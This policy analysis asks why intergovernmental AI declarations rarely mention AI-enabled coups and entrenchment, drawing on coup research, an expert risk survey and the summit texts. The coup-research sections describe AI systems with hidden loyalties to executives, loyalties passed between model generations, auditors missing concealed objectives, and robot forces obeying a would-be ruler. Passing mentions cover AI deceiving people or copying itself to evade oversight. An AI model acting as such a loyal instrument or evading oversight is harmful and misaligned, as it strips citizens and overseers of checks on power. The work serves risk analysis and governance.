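# Why AI-enabled power concentration is nearly absent from intergovernmental risk agendas

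## What AI-enabled power concentration means and why its absence needs explaining

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of advanced AI by a small group to gain or keep power that others cannot check. Researchers warn that a few people could seize a state by using AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, that existing rulers could make themselves impossible to remove, and that a handful of firms or countries could monopolise a technology everyone else depends on. In their joint declarations, resolutions and treaties on AI risks, governments often address concentrated markets and unequal access to the technology, but they rarely mention coups or leaders who use AI to stay in power permanently.

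*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), published by the research institute Forethought, gives the most detailed account of the coup danger. Judging whether governments' silence about this danger is surprising requires assessing how good that account is and distinguishing between the several worries that are called concentrated power.

### Three kinds of concentration

Political concentration is unchecked control over a state, gained by a coup or kept by entrenchment, in which those already in office remove the means by which others could replace them. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. In such a slide, often called an executive coup, the head of state packs the courts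 and the legislature with loyalists and rewrites the law to give the executive more power. There may be no clear date when it happens. The fear is that advanced AI would make such slides easier, though it played no part in Venezuela's.

Market concentration means that a few firms control chips, cloud services or AI models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. In that passage, the paper discusses the technical risk that a fault in one of these services could affect many companies at once.

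Concentration between states, often called the AI divide, means that a few countries hold most AI capability. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors described every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) as based in the United States. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that countries without AI resources react and decide more slowly than countries that have them.

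A remedy for one kind of power concentration may do nothing about another. A competition authority could break up a cloud provider without weakening a president who has a robot army loyal to them personally. A treaty that spread compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, across fifty countries might make it easier for their rulers to entrench themselves. So deploring the AI divide in a declaration does not by itself address the risk of coups.

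But these kinds of power concentration reinforce one another. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, applies that argument to the inputs of AI. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), dependence on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services can also limit a state's capacity to enforce its own rules, including those meant to restrain the suppliers.

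Davidson considers whether market concentration could lead to a coup. His interviewer on AXRP asked why arms manufacturers, with all those fighter planes, do not overthrow governments. Davidson answered that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and that several rival suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one, two or three companies made the AI behind every weapon system, the protection of having many suppliers would also disappear. He admits that this "corporate coup" is the more speculative part of his argument. The nearest precedent he offers is the fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country.

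Concentration between states leads to political power through dependence. Albert Hirschman observed in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political leverage. The supply-chain study finds the same mechanism upstream of AI, where a country with a near-monopoly over refining can exercise power through export licences. Rivalry between states can also concentrate power within them. A government that fears falling behind may gather all AI development into one national project or rush autonomous weapons into service, and either step puts more power within reach of whoever is in charge. A successful coup in the leading country would then give the coup's leaders that country's advantage over all others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a firm or country might make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by filing patents on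 an unprecedented scale or by shaping national and international regulation while it still has influence.

None of these links is automatic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each transition in such a chain must be justified separately, and that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It makes sense to apply the same test to the coup argument.

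### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that, under every government so far, even dictators have depended on other people. Soldiers carry the weapons, civil servants carry out the orders, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to join coups. Even so, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though hardly any were in mature democracies.

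Advanced AI could replace the human cooperation that a coup normally needs. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does this. Davidson and his co-authors consider systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. On the projection they use, the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI became as efficient as a brain, that company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion workers, who would not need sleep. The range is so wide that the estimate is useful only for orders of magnitude. It also doesn't address whom the workers would obey, which is the subject of the report's three risk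 factors.

One is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders. In the report's scenario, tension with a rival power is rising, the military is in a hurry, and the head of state argues that, as commander-in-chief, he should have military robots that obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which comes first. The right behaviour is hard to specify even for people who mean well, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. In the interview, Davidson added that the literal text of the US Constitution might not forbid such an army, although he thinks its intention clearly does.

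Another risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing one person's interests. The paper identifies executives of AI companies as the greatest concern, because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. A hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems used by a government or an army. Researchers have already built models with concealed objectives, but as of April 2025 these were basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether concealment or detection will improve faster. According to the paper, auditors could fail even if detection is possible in principle, because they may have weaker AI than the company they inspect or too little access to its systems.

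The last of the three is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs, a government takeover or a sudden advance by one developer could leave a single project far ahead of the rest. A few executives or officials in that project could then reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security. This would give them strategic advice, legal analysis and cyber capabilities that nobody else could match, which they could use to bring about the other two conditions. A head of state might ask the systems for a plan to get loyal AI into the army, or a chief executive might use them to hide an AI system's loyalty so well that outsiders could not find it.

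The report also describes paths to concentrated power that don't involve robot forces. A head of state could use AI to win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively under laws the state never had the staff to enforce, and replace the employees of bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, an effect known as the resource curse, and the same might happen to a government that depended on taxes from AI companies.

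### Ten officials or two

A leader who needs fewer people to carry out an unlawful order is more likely to succeed. Suppose ten officials must agree to the order, and each agrees with probability 0.5, independently of the others. All ten agree with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If AI does the work of eight of them, only two must agree, and the probability rises to 0.5^2, or 1 in 4. The order is then 256 times as likely to be carried out, even though each remaining official is as likely to refuse as before.

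The effect depends on how reluctant officials are. If each would agree with probability 0.9, all ten would agree about 35% of the time and two would agree 81% of the time, so replacing eight of them with AI only slightly more than doubles the probability. AI would therefore make the most difference in countries where officials are likely to refuse. That fits the report's claim that established democracies, which have been nearly immune to military coups, could lose part of their immunity.

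The weak assumption is that the officials decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, a study that Davidson relies on, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some summon the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. When decisions depend on each other in this way, ten officials may all give way together far more often than once in a thousand times, or one open refusal may make the coup fail. Very small forces have succeeded, including the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

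History thus suggests that the need for cooperation was never as strong a barrier as the multiplication implies, and that AI would weaken it by less than a factor of 256. The assumption of independence also fails for AI, because if one copy of a model would obey the order, very probably all would. If one copy has a 50% chance of obeying, the chance that ten copies all obey is therefore close to 50%. Davidson thinks a plotter would need the loyalty of only a tenth of a military's AI systems, provided the others did nothing in a crisis.

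### Wealth, elections and entrenchment

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, takes a wider view in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She describes economic dominance as well as deliberate seizures of power, and also what she calls epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

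Hadshar begins her account of the economic route by saying that power is still fairly dispersed. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI could do most of that work, much of the money might go to whoever owned the AI. That money would also buy more than it does now. A billionaire today has to find, persuade and organise people, and organisations stop working well beyond a certain size, whereas an owner of AI could pay for more copies. In the extreme case, one country or company would outgrow the rest of the world combined, but Hadshar lists demanding conditions for this. It would have to start with more than half of world output, be willing to forgo gains from trade, and be disciplined enough to keep its technology from spreading. She calls all these economic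 routes quite speculative.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described what such a world might look like from the inside. In this scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties pick the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete over who will give the most generous handouts to people who no longer have jobs. A few oligarchs control foreign policy and investment. Nobody has staged a coup or abolished a vote. The scenario doesn't fit neatly under either market concentration or political concentration, and diplomats would have no settled term for it in a declaration.

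The biggest change AI could bring is in how firmly power can be entrenched. Strikes would have no effect if workers were no longer needed, and an uprising against automated forces would have little chance of success. AI systems might also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. When an interviewer objected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell, Hadshar replied that rivals played a part in each case, since other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no rivals. Even if several powers remained, AI might let them make agreements that enforced themselves forever, although she is not sure this will be technically possible.

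### The main objections

These two works draw on good evidence that rulers need cooperation and that people have stopped some of them by refusing to cooperate. The rest of the evidence consists of forecasts and invented scenarios, and neither work reports a case of an AI-enabled coup.

Both works make their claims conditional on much more advanced systems, so critics can say that AI may never become capable enough, or that no developer will get far ahead of the others. Hadshar says that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she would worry only about moderate concentration of a kind seen before. The survey of AI researchers that she cites gives even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but puts the full automation of occupations at 2116. Davidson and his co-authors answer that safeguards must be in place before the capabilities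 arrive. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about how likely the risk is.

A more political objection is that almost everyone would lose from AI-enabled power concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so they would band together to prevent it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, asked why citizens who had fought for decades to get the vote would give it up. Hadshar expects them to keep the vote but expects it to matter less, because checks and balances that evolved for human speeds may not keep up, and because people who rely on AI to follow events may not notice what is happening. She also counts the near-universal interest in prevention among her main reasons for hope. These views are compatible, but how much weight to give each is a guess.

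A leader might not trust a robot army, because AI systems that do not reliably do what their makers intend could turn against the leader. Davidson agrees that a leader who knew of such a fault would be unwise to go ahead with a coup. But a leader who wrongly believed the systems were reliable could still carry out the coup, and would then risk losing power to them.

Some concentration might even be useful. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to cut corners on safety, and fewer people could get AI's help in making biological weapons. Hadshar acknowledges that there are trade-offs, but argues that regulation and international coordination can reduce the same dangers, and that a race to hold all the power would make everyone more reckless.

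The objection most relevant to diplomacy is that prevention efforts can backfire. Publicity may give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to try before someone else does. Safeguards can also shift power without reducing it. Government oversight makes a coup by a company harder but abuse by the government easier, and audits that stop companies from hiding loyalties in their models also weaken companies as a check on the state. Hadshar accepts most of this and recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Searching official documents for the word "coup" could therefore miss people who took the risk seriously but chose a milder phrase.

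### What counts as an intergovernmental risk agenda

An intergovernmental risk agenda is the set of risks that states jointly name in declarations, resolutions, treaties and the mandates of joint bodies. It excludes ministers' speeches, national laws and company safety policies. It also excludes expert reports, even those governments paid for, until states adopt their wording in a joint text. Many joint texts are adopted by consensus, without a vote, so determined objectors can weaken or remove wording.

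A clause on political concentration could draw on proposals that Davidson and his co-authors addressed to governments. They want states to buy military AI from several independent providers, to make sure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup, and to keep government AI out of partisan politics. They also suggest international agreements that share decisions about AI development among countries. States could endorse any of these proposals without accusing anyone.

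There is reason to expect some governments to raise the issue, because most countries have no frontier AI developer, and a coup in a country that has one could leave them facing a ruler with no domestic checks and an overwhelming technological lead. These governments would risk little by adding a sentence of concern. But the field is small, so the idea may not have reached their diplomats. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

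The absence has eight possible explanations. More than one could be true, and several predict the same silence. Comparing where else each one predicts silence, and where it predicts discussion, helps to tell them apart.

1. If governments' own interests explain the absence, states should write readily about the power of companies and foreign rivals while leaving their own use of AI alone, above all through national security exemptions, the clauses that take military, intelligence or security uses outside an agreement's scope.
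2. If the cause is non-intervention, the norm that states and international bodies stay out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, then global texts should omit coups and entrenchment whatever the technology, and wording on them should turn up mainly in organisations whose members have already accepted rules against coups.
3. Company resistance should show itself in passages on market concentration, which ought to grow weaker between drafts after firms object, while passages that threaten no firm's business survive.
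4. Under consensus drafting, early drafts and texts put to a vote should contain stronger language than the final documents that every state had to accept.
5. Selective blame would mean that each group of states names the concentration its rivals benefit from and passes over its own.
6. If the newness of the research is to blame, mentions should be almost nonexistent before April 2025 and should increase in the years after it, with some delay for negotiation.
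7. Thin evidence should keep other dangers without a documented case out of the same texts, so that finding such dangers there would count against this explanation.
8. If the division of work among forums is the reason, the missing subject should appear elsewhere, with competition authorities, human rights bodies or regional organisations treating the parts that AI negotiators leave out.

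## How expert rankings compare with the coverage of governance documents

A large survey suggests that specialists take AI-enabled power concentration seriously, so its absence from joint declarations needs explaining. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks. A related project sorted about 1,000 laws, bills and other governance documents by the same 24 risks, so the experts' ratings can be compared with what the documents cover.

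### What the experts rated

The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

For each risk, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things such as rights, democracy or privacy. Experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards ("business as usual") and another assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

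"Power centralization", the survey's name for the category, ranked fourth of 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means little. Under business as usual, the experts gave power centralization an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to 11%, making it one of only five risks that stayed above 10%.

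These figures come from the experts who said they knew the subject. For power centralization there were 80, and they may be unusually worried about it. But the researchers also asked the whole panel to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% chose power centralization. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen more often, at 26.8%.

### How much of this concerns coups

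The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its definition covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own or can use powerful AI systems. The harm it describes is inequality. A coup would fit the definition, since a military junta is a group, but the wording is more likely to make readers think of companies.

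The experts' comments are consistent with this. One noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, now mainly AI companies, made up 38% of it, roughly four times their share five years earlier. Another expected established firms to use their control of compute and distribution to force new AI laboratories to close or sell. In the comment closest to political concentration, an expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance. The researchers published only a selection of five comments on this risk. None of the five described a coup, though unpublished comments may have.

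The severity scale makes the 18% still harder to interpret. For democratic harm, the scale rates "authoritarian takeover" as severe, one level below catastrophic, and reserves catastrophic for global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An expert could therefore expect an AI-enabled coup in one country without raising their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Financial losses reach the top level more easily. One participant, commenting on unemployment, pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the scale would count it as a catastrophe, even in a future that went well for society. A monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion would also count. Experts could therefore put the probability of a coup above or below 18%.

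Some experts may also have counted the danger of a coup under other categories when giving their ratings. The weapons category includes autonomous weapons, the dangerous capabilities category includes persuasion and political strategy, and a separate category covers surveillance and propaganda meant to manipulate politics.

In their discussion, the researchers come closer to the coup argument, citing an analysis that suggests strikes and votes may matter less as AI replaces people. They look to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements for remedies, because developers' safety teams cannot fix the structure of a market. As examples of risks that cross borders and call for international coordination, they list weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and competitive dynamics, but not power centralization, even though their own results rank it near the top.

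The panel was not a random sample. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other panelists came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. About four fifths of the panel were from Europe or North America, while the researchers list two people from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Twelve panelists worked for governments. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and power centralization is among the risks that have no historical rate to check their estimates against.

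### What the governance documents cover

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) describes a pilot that used a large language model to classify more than 950 of them. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Those six documents are well under 1% of the archive, and probably few of them dealt with a rare subject such as power centralization.

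CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update on 9 April 2026 that covered more than 1,000 documents and recorded whether each was in force. A newsletter summary of the update, learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the team replaced the pilot's five-point scale with a three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) and gave the model new instructions that made it less overconfident. A systematic check of the classifications was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* presented the results.

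In the 2026 version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists power centralization among the five risks that the fewest documents cover, along with AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and environmental harm. The written findings give no percentage for any of them. CSET's summary of the pilot named only the bottom three, which did not include power centralization, so these lists don't show whether its rank changed.

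| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Coverage in documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | In between |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | In between |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | In between |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Among the five least covered |
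| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | In between |

Of the five risks that experts rated most severe, only power centralization is in the bottom group for coverage, but none of the other four is in the top group. The most covered risks are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The MIT team suggests that such subjects may get more coverage because they are more mature or because they fit existing regulatory concepts. If so, part of the mismatch reflects a general preference for familiar regulatory problems.

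The archive's exclusions also lower the score. ETO's *Documentation*, the guide to AGORA from the CSET observatory that runs it, explains that the archive deliberately leaves out laws of general application, such as securities regulation and civil rights law. That rule would also exclude ordinary antitrust statutes and the criminal law on insurrection, which are a country's main legal defences against monopolies and coups, so a legislature that relied on these laws would appear to have neglected the subject.

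The language model's known errors mostly exaggerate coverage, so they are unlikely to explain a low rank. The model tends to record coverage wherever a document uses governance vocabulary. A note on an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model applied the category "governance failure" too inaccurately for its high rank to be reliable.

Coverage also differs from priority. A count gives an abandoned bill the same weight as a law in force. The newsletter summary reports that 43% of the documents classed as binding law were defunct and 44% were in force. A single treaty article could matter more than many abandoned bills. Surveys that ask people to rank their priorities, as some United Nations consultations did, measure priority more directly.

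### What American documents can show about diplomacy

Most documents in the archive are English-language texts from the United States, and most of those are federal, so the mapping doesn't measure the intergovernmental risk agenda. Users can divide the chart of risks by issuing authority and jurisdiction, and they can look up individual international documents in the document view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. But the written findings cover the archive as a whole and give no separate result for intergovernmental documents.

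The American bias is still useful for comparing explanations. A bill in the US Congress needs no foreign government's consent, and a country that regulates its own companies and officials is not interfering in another's affairs, so neither consensus drafting nor the norm of non-intervention can explain why such a bill omits power centralization. If the neglect in domestic documents is real, those two explanations can account only for any additional neglect in joint texts. Governments' own interests, company resistance and the newness of the research could affect both kinds of document.

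The list of neglected risks only partly supports the idea that thin evidence explains the neglect. AI welfare is speculative, and there is no documented case of an AI-enabled coup. But environmental harm is also in the bottom five, even though data centres' electricity use is comparatively easy to measure. The experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, so it is another risk that greatly concerns experts but gets little coverage in governance documents.

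A smaller comparison, the blog post *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 instruments against 29 types of risk, counting only what each instrument requires. The instruments include the European Union's AI Act and at least one joint declaration by governments, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The scores are one person's judgement. The post argues that companies' commitments leave out market concentration because no company will write binding rules about its own dominance. That is plausible for company policies, but it doesn't explain the omissions of states.

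### Europe and Africa

European specialists ranked concentration of power first among AI's risks to democracy in a 2024 survey. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry representatives in two rounds between April and June that year. Respondents could choose up to three AI risks to democratic societies. Twelve of 22 people (55%) chose "Concentration of power to AI companies", which concerns market concentration, while 46% chose disinformation.

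None of the eight risks on the questionnaire was a leader or government using AI to escape control. The closest was "privacy and surveillance", which five people chose. Respondents could raise other dangers in a comment box, but we can't infer from the 55% figure how they would have rated a coup. Academics and think-tank staff, not diplomats, wrote the list a year before *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared. The omission fits the explanation that the research is new, although a survey about European regulation would in any case tend to ask about things the European Union regulates.

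Twelve respondents also chose the concentration of power in "the largest US-based AI companies" and the risk of regulatory capture by industry as one of the main gaps in the European Union's approach. Because these companies are foreign, this answer combines market concentration with the concentration of power between states. Selective blame would produce this pattern, but the researchers supplied the wording. Despite its concern about concentration, the panel ranked antitrust and open-source policies fourth among five tasks for AI governance, although the ranking was close. In the second round, 19 respondents leaned against making the safety of frontier AI the main focus of international cooperation, with a mean agreement of 2.68 out of 5.

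African governments have particular reason to care about who controls AI, because their countries mostly use frontier systems built elsewhere. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, together with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. It separates near-term dangers such as disinformation from "structural" ones, which include the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies and the weakening of democratic accountability. Its account of structural risk cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, so its categories come closer to the concentration of political power than those of the European survey.

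All the strategies strongly emphasize AI as a means of development. Iluobe and Selvan rate attention to safety as high in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies and low in those of six other countries. The risks the documents discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's strategy also names "data colonialism", a form of power concentration between states, and the power of platforms, a form of market concentration. Overall, the documents give little attention to power concentration and democratic erosion. Structural risks are peripheral even in the African Union's continental strategy, which is an intergovernmental text. However, the published tables score safety as a whole, so they do not show how many documents mention concentrated power.

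Iluobe and Selvan suggest that governments short of money for health, schools and electricity may put distant risks aside, but they consider this explanation incomplete because some of the harms have already occurred. They add that near-term dangers have identifiable victims and fit rules that officials already know how to write, whereas the danger from concentrated power is diffuse and hard to turn into policy. They also cite research on how large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

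The African findings are hard to explain by self-interest or selective blame alone. Governments with no frontier company to protect could easily criticise foreign firms and richer states, yet most of these documents contain little such criticism. But the sample excludes some material because of its language, and most African states have no AI strategy to examine. Governments may also leave such criticism out of a national strategy intended to attract investment, and could still make it in a joint declaration.

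## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint declaration, and these are the best-known statements of governments' shared concerns about AI. None of them mentions coups or entrenchment. Only the Paris statement mentions market concentration, while governments promised at all four summits to address unequal access to AI between countries.

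Many of the same governments took part each time, so the declarations show changes over time more directly than an archive of mostly American laws. The declarations are not legally binding, so a government could have endorsed a sentence about concentrated power without taking on any duty to act.

| Summit | Dangers named | Wording on concentration | Democracy and sovereignty | Who endorsed or refused |
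|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias; loss of privacy | Between states: the digital divide and the "development gap" | Human rights, but not democracy; room for "national circumstances" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
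| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | A "broad range of risks", without details | Between states: AI and digital divides | "Democratic values" and the rule of law | 10 countries and the EU; China not among them |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Between states: the same divides | Human rights, but not democracy | 27 countries and the EU; China not among them |
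| Paris, February 2025 | Inequality, energy use, effects on jobs, threats to reliable information | Market: "avoiding market concentration". Between states: digital divides | Human rights, but not democracy; countries' "ownership" of their own strategies | About 60 governments and regional bodies, including China; the US and UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No list of risks; "potential security aspects" and demand for energy | Between states: affordable access for all countries | "Respecting national sovereignty"; "democratizing" in the sense of wider access | 90 countries, including the US, UK and China, and two organisations |

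### Bletchley's two main dangers

The first summit was meant to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That aim shaped the list of risks in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration begins with AI already used in areas such as housing, schools and courts, and affirms the need to address problems such as bias, privacy and accountability. It then turns to the "frontier", where the signatories see substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that act against what people want. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accepted that the harm could be catastrophic.

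An AI-enabled coup, such as a president ordering automated forces to close parliament, would be an intentional misuse, and the declaration's general wording could cover it. But the declaration's examples suggest hackers and makers of biological weapons. Its warning about control fits a coup even less well, because someone trying to seize a state needs AI that reliably follows their intent. Better methods of control would make the plan more likely to work unless developers also settled whose orders the systems must refuse.

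The remedies in the Bletchley Declaration matched the dangers it named. The signatories asked developers to test their systems and wanted more transparency from "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". They planned to adopt risk-based policies, which could differ by country, and to build more expertise in the public sector. They proposed no comparable check on how governments use AI. This omission is what one would expect if governments were protecting their own interests, but it is weak evidence that they were. Private companies were building nearly all the leading models in 2023, so any meeting about those models would have paid most attention to companies.

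Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Bletchley complemented broader discussions of social effects and benefit-sharing at the United Nations, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That division of work could explain why the declaration left out market concentration, which the OECD had studied for decades, but it explains less well why the declaration left out coups. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The coup argument depends on AI of roughly that power, so Bletchley was a more natural place to discuss it than the other forums.

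### Seoul's non-state actors

Australia's Department of Industry reproduces the three Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration and an annex on safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but endorsed none of the Seoul texts.

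The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about who might misuse AI. They worried about models that could help "non-state actors" make or use chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without approval. The state is the likely victim and the protector in the first case, and people in general lose control in the second. Neither case describes an official or chief executive who has lawful access to a powerful system and turns it against the constitution.

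The ministers recognised a duty to manage the risks of frontier models, but only those that are "commercially or publicly available". This limit matters for political concentration because it may exclude systems that an army commissions for itself or that a company reserves for its own executives, and such systems are central to the coup report.

The ministers may also have chosen the risks on their list because they wanted ones they could measure. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, and to have their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, share evaluation methods. An evaluator can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but can't learn from testing the model whether a government intends to use it to stay in office. Auditors could check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone, but a military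 system that is openly loyal to its owner might pass every such test, because it would be doing what its owner asked.

The leaders' declaration is the only summit text that refers to democracy as a way of governing. Its signatories wanted cooperation on AI to "protect and promote democratic values". A day later, all eleven also endorsed the ministers' statement, which mentions human rights but not democracy. Other governments endorsed that statement too, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. Consensus drafting could explain the difference, since a larger and more varied group contains more possible objectors. But the two texts don't show that anyone objected to the phrase, and the ministers may have had no use for it because they were writing about practical measures.

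The smaller group consisted of the Group of Seven wealthy democracies, the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. It did not need agreement from China or Saudi Arabia, yet it named neither coups nor entrenchment. Objections from authoritarian governments therefore cannot fully explain their absence.

### Paris and the clause on market concentration

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people from some 30 countries at Bletchley. President Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the main subjects were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that discussions of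 companies' safety frameworks and new security threats had to be held in hotels around the city, outside the official programme.

The change of subject made room for market concentration, which France had listed among the topics for leaders to discuss when it was planning the summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent EU delegations the text for adoption, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The third of its six priorities is to make innovation thrive by creating the conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". The clause remained in the statement that governments adopted.

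The sensible reading of the clause is that dominance by a few firms would hold back innovation and industry, though a reader could take the loose wording to mean that market concentration drives industrial recovery. On the first reading, the clause is about economic performance and does not connect a firm's market share to its influence over a government.

The statement includes no competition measure to implement the clause. Its actions are a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, joint work on energy, and a network of observatories to study jobs. The platform comes closest to a remedy because it would help projects obtain data, computing power and money, which might make them less dependent on the largest companies. But the statement justifies it mainly as a way to support public-interest projects and reduce digital divides.

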